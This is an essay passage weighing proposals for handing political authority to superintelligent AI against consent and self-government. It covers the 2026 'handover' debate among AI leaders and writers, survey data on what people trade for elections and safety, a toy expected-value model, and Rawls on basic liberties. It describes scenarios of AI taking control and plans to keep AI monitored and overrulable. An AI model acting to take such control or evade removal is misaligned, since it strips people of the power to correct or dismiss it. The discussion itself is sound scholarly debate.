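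Supporters of AI rule could borrow Madison's reply and argue that people born after a nuclear war would not have consented to the war either, and that most of them might well prefer an AI ruler to a ruined world. But the generations after Madison could still change their constitution, renegotiate the debt or refuse to pay it. Germany's constitution forbids the abolition of some of its principles, which also limits later generations, but mainly to preserve their power to govern themselves. A permanent handover to an AI would take that power away. Holding a new vote every 19 years would answer Jefferson's objection, but the AI's rule would then no longer be permanent.

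### The handover dispute of 2026

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander, whom Teslo calls the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley, published *Against Against Handover*, a defence of handing control to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates successionism from handoverism, which critics tend to confuse. Successionists think that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if humans suffer for it. Ginevra Lily Davis, for example, has written that humanity may exist to build its successor. Handoverists put human interests first and think that putting AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and says that almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

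He describes five versions of it, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name recalls Kemal Atatürk, who modernised Turkey under one-party rule. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, and a night-watchman state is one that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. These versions need different kinds of authorisation. An AI president whom voters could dismiss would not be an AI ruler, but "God" clearly would be.

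Teslo believes that Alexander favours "God". In this version, people build a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the aims they intended. Alexander would then let the AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, and asks why people should not simply tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

Evidence that only a few hundred engineers could follow might convince them, but their confidence would not amount to permission from eight billion people. The instruction also seems to go further than Raz would allow, since his authorities must act on reasons their subjects already have, and this AI would choose people's goals as well as the means of reaching them. Alexander could answer that a fully aligned AI would see fit to do only what was good for people. It might even conclude that people should govern themselves, and decline to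 rule.

Teslo, a scientist and writer, doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or where most of humanity would get to consent to one. An AI could fully satisfy Alexander's condition, which concerns its character, and still lack the consent she is looking for. She also asks how people would be useful to one another when AI did all the work, and the promised utopia looks to her closer to a dystopia.

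She has found few concrete accounts of how a handover would work, and considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Vagueness is a particular problem for consent. A patient who signs a form without knowing which operation the surgeon plans has not agreed to very much. Forms of AI rule differ at least as much as operations do, from an AI that only protects people from violence to one with almost unlimited power.

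According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies accepts some form of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is her impression from conversations, not the result of a survey, and it combines people who welcome a handover with people who are resigned to one. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

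Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, lectured on this sense of resignation at Harvard in October and later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He said people agree because they feel this future is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

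A handover to an AI would depend on decisions that people make, such as whether to train a larger model or let it run a ministry, so it is not inevitable, and the question of who could authorise it still applies. Companies might feel unable to stop because their competitors would carry on. That is a reason to seek an agreement among them, but it does not give any of them permission to decide for everyone else.

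In 1985 the sociologist Charles Tilly compared states to protection rackets. He distinguished a legitimate protector, who shields people from a danger he did not create, from a racketeer, who creates the danger and then charges for the shield. Nuclear weapons existed long before AI companies did, so an AI that guarded against them would be more like the protector. An AI whose main purpose was to guard against other superintelligences would be more doubtful, especially if its builders had helped start the race to create them. Many builders believe that someone else would have built the technology anyway. If they are right, they have less control over the danger than a racketeer does.

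### What company leaders say

The dispute reached the general press on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's article. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also mentioned a product slide from several years earlier, made public in a court case, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often advocated human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

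Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He compared rule by AI with autocracy and argued that an autocrat's greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-government. His argument is close to Estlund's position because it treats the ruler's competence as irrelevant.

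Amodei also distinguished between letting an AI govern and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with his earlier statements. In 2024 he said that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them. In a February 2026 interview that Mills cites, he said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But a hospital can let an AI choose treatments, or a laboratory can let one manage its staff, without giving up the power to dismiss it. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than an AI would.

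A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify as a task. He suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. The AI would be something like a very powerful civil service if voters could overrule its allocation, but it would be ruling them if they could not. The passage, as Mills reports it, does not make clear which he had in mind. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reads the essay as a picture of people living under "loving, paternalistic intelligences".

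Williams does not believe the denial. He argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

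Mowshowitz (2026), however, says in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts that Amodei wrote. Mowshowitz does not defend the companies' plans, so his judgement carries some weight. Brown's remark is better evidence of what Brown expects than of what Amodei wants. The evidence supports Williams better if he means that Anthropic might drift into a handover than if he means that Amodei secretly hopes for one.

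Other executives had rejected handover before Axios published its article. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, has also disavowed the consensus that Ball described, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk, by contrast, repeated his old prediction that people will become like pet Labradors, the future that Sparrow warned against.

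Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because all the companies sell products that automate more and more work. He has a point, since their statements don't commit them to leaving any particular decision to people, but his own statement doesn't either. He did say that companies may need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because the systems could otherwise advance faster than people can control them.

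Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that Amodei invokes democratic processes while working to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for. Inventors do not usually hold referendums, and the public can still regulate ordinary inventions afterwards because they cannot take over the government. A law passed after AI is invented can also be democratic, but if a superintelligence could take over the government, the last decision people could be sure of controlling would be whether to build it. Companies are making that decision now. Lovely is confident that people would vote against building it, but that is a prediction about public opinion and does not settle who has the authority to decide.

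### Whether opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, he thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He concludes that if nobody can say what to do even with an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

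The instability comes from competition. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that opposing handover is easy in principle, but that working to bring about the machine future has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades. Kulveit and his co-authors described the same pressure. If it led to a handover, nobody would have authorised the whole, although some manager or minister would have approved each step.

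OpenAI has proposed limits meant to prevent this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit its capability. They say there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability (quoted in Downes, 2026).

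Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the wording, because a limit that evolves could rise as fast as the technology does, and the principles as Downes quotes them don't name anyone with the right to set it. But it is too harsh on the idea of limiting the gap in ability between people and AI, since that gap is what would make an AI impossible to overrule.

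Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has described what people would have to do to stay in control of AI. As Mowshowitz summarises the plan, people would use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present path this will fail and people will quickly lose control. Success would depend on limiting how fast AI improves, and he has found no good way to choose or enforce such a limit. His plan also relies on aligned systems for much of the guarding, so people would have to make sure they could still remove those systems from that role.

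Another proposal is to give everyone an AI, so that no single one can rule. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two in charge. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, has worked out how this might come about. He wants to preserve individual liberty, and distinguishes his proposal from one in which people vote on what a single AI should do, because a majority could use that AI to force its wishes on everyone else. If a developer first built a superintelligence and only then shared it, people would depend on the developer's generosity. Dickens therefore suggests going in small steps:

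1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve the technology only slightly, so that the new AI could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new version, and repeat.

A developer who kept a new version for itself would then risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. How small the steps must be depends on the developer's share of the world's computing power. Suppose that share is a tenth, and that strength in a conflict is computing power multiplied by the quality of the AI running on it. The new AI would have to be more than nine times as good as the old one to defeat everyone else together. If the share were a third, an AI more than twice as good would be enough, and if it were half, any improvement would do. The calculation also assumes that everyone else joins forces in time, which people threatened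 by a powerful aggressor have often failed to do.

This plan is attractive because nobody has to authorise a ruler. Each person would decide what to delegate to her own assistant and could change her mind. But Dickens gives the gradual approach only about a 1% to 10% chance of working. If attack is easier than defence, a single malicious person could use a personal AI to cause a catastrophe, which is what Bostrom's surveillance scheme was meant to prevent. Slow, even progress would also need a binding international agreement, monitoring of computer chips and some way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. Dickens thinks a treaty to pause the building of dangerous AI would be safer, and no harder to achieve because it would need much the same measures.

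This supports Mowshowitz's case for not building superintelligence, but it also shows how demanding that alternative is. A government that secretly broke a treaty banning superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, so every government would have to trust the inspectors more than the Soviet Union trusted Baruch's. A treaty body strong enough to enforce the ban would also need authority over countries that had not agreed to it. But it would consist of people whom governments could replace, unlike an AI ruler.

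Dickens raises two further problems with spreading AI widely. First, it would protect only those who can use an assistant to defend their interests, which factory-farmed chickens cannot do. A benevolent ruler might do more for animals than eight billion humans with AI assistants would. Second, he fears that many superintelligent agents with different goals might fight one another, or threaten torture to get their way and then carry out the threat. They would be in the position of Fearon's two gunslingers, and might decide, as Hobbes's subjects did, to set up a common ruler. People could then be governed by an AI that their own assistants had authorised for them.

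## What people say they would accept

No country has voted on whether to be ruled by an AI, so the closest evidence of what people would accept comes from surveys. In almost every country, over 90% of people say they prefer democracy to alternatives such as military rule. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, point out that people can say this without giving anything up, and that some may hide undemocratic opinions. They therefore designed an experiment in which people had to give up one good thing to get another.

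### The price of free elections

In late 2021 and early 2022, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each participant saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. Some societies chose their national government through free elections and others did not. They also differed in whether they had public health care, whether they rewarded effort over personal connections, whether they were relatively equal, their average income, and the income the participant would have there. The researchers set all of these features at random, so the societies with elections were on average no richer or fairer than the others, and any higher average rating they received would be due to the elections.

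The price of elections is their effect on the ratings divided by the effect of extra personal income. The table shows both effects as shares of the combined effect of all six features.

| Country | Free elections | Extra income equal to the national average | Price of elections, in average incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.4% | 25.2% | 1.7 |
| France | 36.4% | 15.4% | 2.4 |
| United States | 51.6% | 23.5% | 2.2 |

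An American with an average income would therefore want about 3.2 times as much income before accepting a society without elections. This figure extrapolates far beyond the choices people actually made, because the survey offered personal incomes of only 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average. Participants may also have assumed that a country without elections would censor the press or jail dissidents. A mild AI ruler might do neither, and people might then accept less money to give up elections.

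Adserà and colleagues also used their results to predict when a majority would choose the undemocratic society. About three-quarters would choose democracy if the two societies were otherwise identical. If higher incomes were its only advantage, the undemocratic society would need to make everyone about 400% richer to win a majority in Brazil and France, and about 500% richer in the United States. A slight majority of the French would give up elections without any rise in income if the undemocratic society provided public health care and rewarded effort, and the democratic one did neither. An AI that provided health care and rewarded effort might therefore win over more French voters than one that made them rich.

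### Elections compared with safety

An AI ruler mainly offers security, which the first experiment left out. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) added it in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, which surveyed eight countries in the spring of 2025, with about 2,000 participants in most of them. They represented security as how often people were afraid to walk alone in their neighbourhood at night. They also varied personal income much more than the first experiment did, from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average.

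The table shows the price that the median participant put on elections, and the two features that best predicted which society people chose.

| Country | Price of elections, as a share of average income | Best predictor | Second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | Elections | Income |
| United States | 119% | Elections | Income |
| Mexico | 90% | Income | Elections |
| South Africa | 80% | Income | Elections |
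| Philippines | 67% | Income | Elections |
| India (cities) | 46% | Income | Safety |
| Singapore | 41% | Safety | Income |
| China (cities) | 27% | Income | Safety |

The value people placed on safety varied less across countries. In most of them, rarely feeling afraid at night instead of often was worth about one average income to participants, and it was worth more in Singapore and the United States. Chinese participants therefore valued safety roughly three times as much as elections, while Argentines valued elections more.

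The American price is about half what it was in the first experiment. Americans may have come to care less about elections, but in the new survey they also had to consider safety and larger differences in income. Because the same researchers got such different figures from similar methods, the prices are more useful for comparing countries than for predicting what anyone would actually accept.

Elections mattered about as much to participants with high imaginary incomes as to those with low ones. But it would take more money to compensate those with high incomes for losing elections, because extra money meant less to them. An AI ruler that had already made people rich would find it harder to buy their consent with more money.

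The country people lived in accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, compared with about 30% for safety. One explanation is that, like Elster's fox, people who have never had free elections may have stopped wanting them. People in China may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they want elections, even indirectly. Culture could matter too. But losing freedom doesn't always make people value it less. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that people who had lived under communist regimes were less willing than others to sacrifice their rights. If memory explains this reluctance, an AI ruler might face the most resistance from its first subjects and much less from their grandchildren.

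Fear of crime is very different from fear of war, because people who walk home at night can judge the danger from experience, but hardly anyone has experienced a nuclear attack. The World Values Survey, a series of international polls, includes the broader question of whether freedom or security matters more. Adserà and colleagues note that freedom was the more popular answer in only five of more than 60 countries between 2017 and 2022. The question doesn't specify who would provide the security or how much freedom people would give up for it, so a person who chose security might have been thinking of a few more police officers.

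### How fear changes the answer

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers ask people who were actually in danger about giving up freedom. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the 2020 paper, analysed about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey that ran from March 2020 to January 2021, and about 13,000 came from a longer survey in the spring of 2020. Participants rated from 0 to 10 their agreement that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" to protect society's health. The researchers counted any answer above 5 as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77% were willing on average. The share ranged from 42% in Japan to 83% in China.

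People more worried about the disease were more willing to give up rights, but that alone doesn't show that the worry was the cause. The researchers tested this in two ways, first by using weekly changes in COVID-19 deaths in each region and adjusting for how strict the local rules were. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in worry made people 10.5 percentage points more willing to sacrifice their own rights and 17.4 points more willing to let the government control the media.

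They also ran an experiment outside China. A random half of the participants saw screens explaining how quickly an epidemic can grow, with photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. The researchers estimated that the added worry made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their rights, about 14 points more willing to relax democratic rights and procedures, and 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app. In a separate study, people's answers matched what they did when they could direct a $1,000 donation to a civil liberties group or have the researchers promote a petition against lockdowns, so they seem to have meant what they said.

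If a few screens can change people's minds this much, a company that wanted public support for an AI ruler could win some by publicising near-misses with nuclear weapons. That would not necessarily be manipulation. The screens were informative, and most people underestimate how fast an epidemic grows, so some participants may have changed their minds because they understood the danger better. The bigger problem is that the choice would be permanent. The survey asked about a crisis, after which people could expect to get their rights back. If they voted for a permanent ruler in the week after a nuclear accident, they could not vote again once they felt calmer.

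People were also more demanding about specific measures than about rights in general. The longer survey asked how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 that would otherwise be lost, before participants would support it. Participants who had not seen the screens answered, on average, 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's. The screens lowered these averages by about 11 and 14. Phone tracking is much milder than Bostrom's surveillance tags, which would record sound and video all day. Many people who said they would sacrifice their freedoms might therefore reject the particular sacrifices an AI ruler asked for.

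### Trust in whoever holds the power

In the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed about 1,450 Americans by telephone. Their article *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004) reports that 45% thought Americans would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The other 55% wanted to preserve freedom above all, even if some risk of terrorism remained.

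Davis and Silver found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties, but this depended on how much they trusted the federal government. Those who distrusted it were unwilling no matter how threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing than white or Latino Americans, which Davis and Silver thought might reflect their long struggle for civil rights. In 2020, Alsan and colleagues similarly found that Black Americans were less willing than white Americans to give up rights to fight COVID-19, although the disease had hit their communities especially hard. In every country studied, poorer and less educated people were less willing than richer and better educated ones. People who have less influence over a government seem more reluctant to give it extra powers, perhaps because they expect it to use those powers against them.

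Under an AI ruler, everyone would be in that position, and few people trust AI. In an interview about Pew Research Center surveys, the podcast host Rob Wiblin discussed the finding that 51% of AI experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the American public. That gap makes the experts poor judges of what other people would accept. If Davis and Silver's finding applies to AI, making people more afraid of war would do little to win over those who distrust the AI or the company that built it.

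### Polls about AI rule

In November 2026, as the handover dispute reached the general press, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported a poll about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 American adults. 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", not just the disasters that safety researchers try to prevent.

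The same poll asked about a life like that of well-cared-for pet dogs. Koenfucius (2026) describes this in *Rule by AI* as a blissful existence without material worries, with almost all work and decisions left to AI. Two-thirds of respondents rejected it. This is close to the future that Minsky joked about and Sparrow warned against, but respondents could have objected to losing control, to having no work or simply to the comparison with a dog. An AI guard that only prevented war might be more popular, because it would leave people their jobs and most of their decisions.

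The question about a world run by superintelligent AI is more relevant to benevolent rule. Koenfucius's article, which he presents as an interview with Claude, describes the AI in that question as benevolent and able to prevent harm. If this description is accurate, most respondents rejected a good ruler and not just a dangerous one. But people may not believe a pollster who says an AI is benevolent, just as many people who refused Nozick's machine worried that it would break down. Some of the 59% may have been rejecting the AI they expected rather than the one described.

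ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized an earlier Blue Rose survey, about AI and the cost of living, as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. According to ITIF, the last slide showed that the survey's aim was to find which statements about AI increased support for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies, so it has its own interest in how people see AI. Its criticism is a good reason to look for other surveys on the same subject as the later poll, though it doesn't show that the later poll was biased.

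One such survey suggests that Americans' doubts about a life without work are real. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll that Elon University conducted in May 2026. Offered two statements, 64% of respondents agreed that AI would undermine their sense of purpose by replacing humans in most tasks, and the other 36% agreed that it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. The 64% is close to Blue Rose's 65% against a world without work, although the questions differ.

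Another comparison shows how much wording can matter. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people probably hold a view between these answers and choose the closest option.

People's behaviour also differs from what they say about the future. In the Elon University poll, 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on these models for answers. A person can ask an AI for advice and still sincerely want to choose her own government. But their growing use of AI fits Krook's worry that people could hand over one decision after another without ever agreeing to the result.

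### Earlier surveys on replacing politicians

Surveys from before the current generation of AI found more support for giving AI political power, at least in Europe. In 2019 IE University in Madrid reported that one in four Europeans would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, but 69% of people in Britain were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it.

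These results are weak evidence about whether people would accept AI rule. With roughly 250 people per country, each national figure could easily be wrong by six percentage points. Most respondents had probably never used a chatbot, so they had to imagine what an AI legislator would be like. An AI with some of the seats in a parliament also would not rule, because the other members could outvote it and later remove it.

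The 2021 question also combined AI members with a cut in the number of politicians, which was already popular on its own in Italy. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters had approved a plan to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600. Some of the 59% of Italians who supported AI members may have cared mainly about having fewer politicians. Dissatisfaction with politicians can't explain everything, since it is common in Britain too. But where it does explain support for AI, better politicians might satisfy people just as well.

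### Opinion and justification

None of these studies tested the actual bargain, in which people would give up the power to remove their government in return for protection from war. A choice experiment could test it by asking people to choose between societies that differ in whether people can dismiss the government and in the annual risk of nuclear war. Suppose, using invented figures, that being unable to dismiss the government made people 20 percentage points less likely to choose a society, and that each one-point cut in the annual risk made them 8 points more likely to choose it. The risk would then have to fall by 2.5 points to make up for the lost power. Even on Gross's estimate of 2% a year, an AI that abolished nuclear war could cut the risk by only 2 points. However, participants might find it hard to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one, and their answers would still be hypothetical.

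People can also change their minds after trying something. Before a seven-month trial in 2006, most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city, but afterwards a narrow majority voted to keep it. Opposition to AI rule might fade in the same way. However, Stockholm's residents knew they could get rid of the charge, and a trial of AI rule that people could end would not show whether they would accept a ruler they could not remove.

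Even a stable and well-informed majority can be wrong, especially about other people's freedom. In March 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, 93% of respondents to an American poll approved of moving Japanese immigrants away from the Pacific coast, and 59% approved of moving American citizens of Japanese descent as well. The government interned about 120,000 people. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid compensation to the survivors. Similarly, a majority content with an AI ruler might include few of the people the AI treated badly.

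A majority could also be wrong to refuse an AI ruler, for instance if it greatly underestimated the danger of war. But even if their refusal is mistaken, nobody can claim to govern them by consent, whereas telling a pollster that they would accept an AI ruler does not authorise one, because answering a question is not making an agreement.

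## Weighing peace against freedom

People deciding whether to accept an AI ruler would have to weigh a guaranteed loss of freedom against a war that might never happen. Campaigners faced a similar choice in the 1950s, when some wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. The American evangelical magazine Christianity Today (1958) quoted a report that Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected disarmament to bring Communist domination but preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. The magazine asked what kind of idealism would lead people to risk Soviet rule voluntarily.

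Russell had leaned the other way in October 1945, when he wrote that he would prefer a war fought with atomic bombs to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. His values need not have changed between then and 1958. In 1945 there were very few atomic bombs. By 1958 Stalin was dead, and both sides had hydrogen bombs, so a war would have left much less to save.

The philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) thought both sides of the debate were wrong to present a choice between nuclear war and surrender. He called it "patently absurd" to suppose that these were the only alternatives, since the world was living with neither. He thought the balance of terror might last until both powers disarmed under inspection. An AI ruler likewise has to be better than everything free people might do instead, not just better than a war.

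### A simple model

A model can show how much the answer depends on each of these judgements. The model here is invented for illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. It assigns a value of 1 to a free and peaceful future and 0 to a future with nothing of value.

- S is the chance that a free world avoids a catastrophic war.
- L is the value left in a free world after such a war.
- q is the chance that the AI ruler is truly benevolent.
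- f is the share of value that people lose along with their freedom.
- h is the harm done by a ruler that is not benevolent, so that a future under it is worth -h.

The model assumes that a benevolent ruler removes all risk of war. On average, a free world is then worth S + (1 - S)L, and AI rule is worth q(1 - f) - (1 - q)h. AI rule is better when

q(1 - f) - (1 - q)h > S + (1 - S)L.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year, which lies between the median nuclear expert's estimate and David Gross's. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years, S, is then 0.995^100, or about 0.61. Suppose also that the AI has a 90% chance of being benevolent, and that losing their freedom reduces the value of people's future by a fifth. If the value of a future under a ruler that isn't benevolent is zero rather than negative, AI rule scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

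If a catastrophe is final, L is 0 and the free world scores 0.61, which is lower than the score for AI rule. If 70% of the value survives a catastrophe, L is 0.7 and the free world scores higher than AI rule, at 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.7 = 0.88. If the AI has only a 70% chance of being benevolent, AI rule scores 0.56, which is lower than the free world's score even when catastrophe is final.

A ruler that was certain to be benevolent would score 1 - f, so the largest loss of freedom it could justify is the gap between 1 and the free world's score. The table shows this limit at the original risk, and again if treaties halved the yearly risk.

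| Yearly risk | Free world's score if catastrophe is final | Largest f | Free world's score if 70% survives | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.25% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

With the treaties, the ruler that scored 0.72 is the worse option in both cases. Even a perfectly trustworthy ruler would then be the better option only if its rule reduced the value of people's future by no more than about a fifth, or a fifteenth if most of that value would survive a war.

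The result depends heavily on L, and few forecasters would put L at 0 for nuclear war. The median specialist's figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament imply that only about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would cause extinction. If the other catastrophes left 70% of the value, L would be about 0.65 and the free world would score 0.86.

Counting future generations makes both extinction and permanent AI rule worse, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and permanent rule would deprive them of freedom. Suppose humanity could last for a million years and would recover from any war that didn't wipe it out. A war that people survived would then destroy almost none of the future's total value, and only the one catastrophe in 15 that caused extinction would matter. The largest f that a ruler certain to be benevolent could justify would fall to 0.39 / 15,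 or about 0.03. Someone who doubts that civilisation would recover should accept a larger loss.

The 100-year period is arbitrary too. If the risk stayed at 0.5% a year for 500 years, a free world would have only an 8% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which strengthens the case for a permanent ruler. But if people halved the yearly risk every 50 years, their chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 61%, the same as in the original example. The case for permanent rule therefore depends less on today's risk than on whether free people can keep reducing it.

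The calculations so far assume that a bad ruler is no worse than extinction. If h is 1, life under such a ruler is as bad as a free and peaceful future is good, and the AI needs an 89% chance of being benevolent to beat a free world in which catastrophe is final, up from 76% when h is 0. If h is 10, it needs 98%. But a ruler that cared only about peace might leave people with fairly good lives by accident. If such a future were worth 0.4, h would be -0.4. An AI with only a 70% chance of being benevolent would then score 0.68, which is higher than the free world's score.

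The assumption that a benevolent ruler removes all risk is generous, because rivals might fight over who builds it. If the attempt to install it had a one-in-five chance of starting a final war, the ruler's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.58, below the free world's.

No measurement can determine f by itself. The prices that people put on elections in choice experiments offer some evidence, but participants imagined one country without elections, not a world that could never hold them again.

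### Liberties that no benefit can buy

Some philosophers would refuse to weigh peace against freedom in this way. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a just society gives certain basic liberties priority over all other social benefits. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) lists them as freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights covered by the rule of law. For Rawls, these liberties have "absolute weight" against considerations of public good. A government may not take away a group's vote because the group keeps blocking policies that would grow the economy. It may limit a basic liberty only to protect another basic liberty.

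Rawls adds that this holds even when the people who gain from a restriction are the ones whose liberty it limits. A benevolent AI therefore couldn't justify taking those liberties by showing that everybody was better off.

But he gives no priority to liberty in general, and no liberty on his list covers a government's freedom to invade its neighbour. So a ban on war might be no more objectionable than a ban on burglary. An AI guard is harder to reconcile with the political liberties, because citizens could vote on everything except the power that enforced the ban.

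The political theorist Robert Taylor thinks Rawls's argument needs the most repair here. In *The Priority of Liberty*, Taylor (2014) asks why the basic liberties should outweigh any amount of other goods, instead of just counting for a lot. He argues that showing they support something important, such as self-respect, isn't enough, because people can value self-respect highly but accept a tiny loss of it for a large gain elsewhere.

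The defence that Taylor accepts starts from people's interest in forming and revising their own aims, which he ranks above their interest in achieving them. People need freedom of speech, conscience and the person to form aims, so they shouldn't trade these liberties for income, which only helps them achieve the aims they already have. But they can plan their lives without voting. Taylor imagines a country that lets a random tenth of its citizens vote in each election. Politicians would have little reason to abuse the other nine-tenths, because the voters would have much the same interests as everyone else.

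A mild AI ruler could claim that it protects speech and religion better than any parliament, and so leaves people's highest interest intact. Taylor suggests a different defence of political liberty, that people need to take part in self-government to develop their sense of justice. His lottery also differs from AI rule because the random tenth could still remove a bad government on everyone's behalf, whereas nobody could remove the AI.

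### When Rawls would relax the rule

Rawls gives the basic liberties priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", when a society's culture, institutions and wealth allow people to exercise them effectively. Until then, a government may restrict these liberties if this is necessary to reach a condition in which everyone can enjoy them. Taylor takes this to mean that the society must be rich enough for people to form plans of life in a meaningful way, which requires schools, public forums and some leisure. He notes that a constant threat of violent death would also make this difficult. A supporter of AI rule could argue that nuclear weapons pose such a threat to everyone, but the argument applies much better to a besieged city, since most people within range of missiles still choose careers and have children.

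Where conditions are favourable, Rawls accepts limits on political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can no longer work or protect themselves and there is no other way to save the basic liberties. Even a threat to the state's survival is not enough. The limits must also be more or less temporary and serve only to preserve those institutions. Rawls did not think the American Civil War met this standard, since the country held free elections during it. His reasoning also applies to permanent AI rule, because he objects to limits on political speech for partly suspending democracy, and permanent AI rule would suspend it more thoroughly.

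Rawls also rejects a legal test that closely resembles the model above. When the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders in 1951, it asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. Rawls complains that this reads like a maxim of decision theory, suited to a constitution that aims to maximise net advantages. In his example, a democratic people facing an armed autocracy decides that using nuclear weapons would be inhumane and begins to disarm alone, hoping its rival will follow. Rawls accepts that this could be highly dangerous, but he thinks the government must still allow the debate and carry out the decision.

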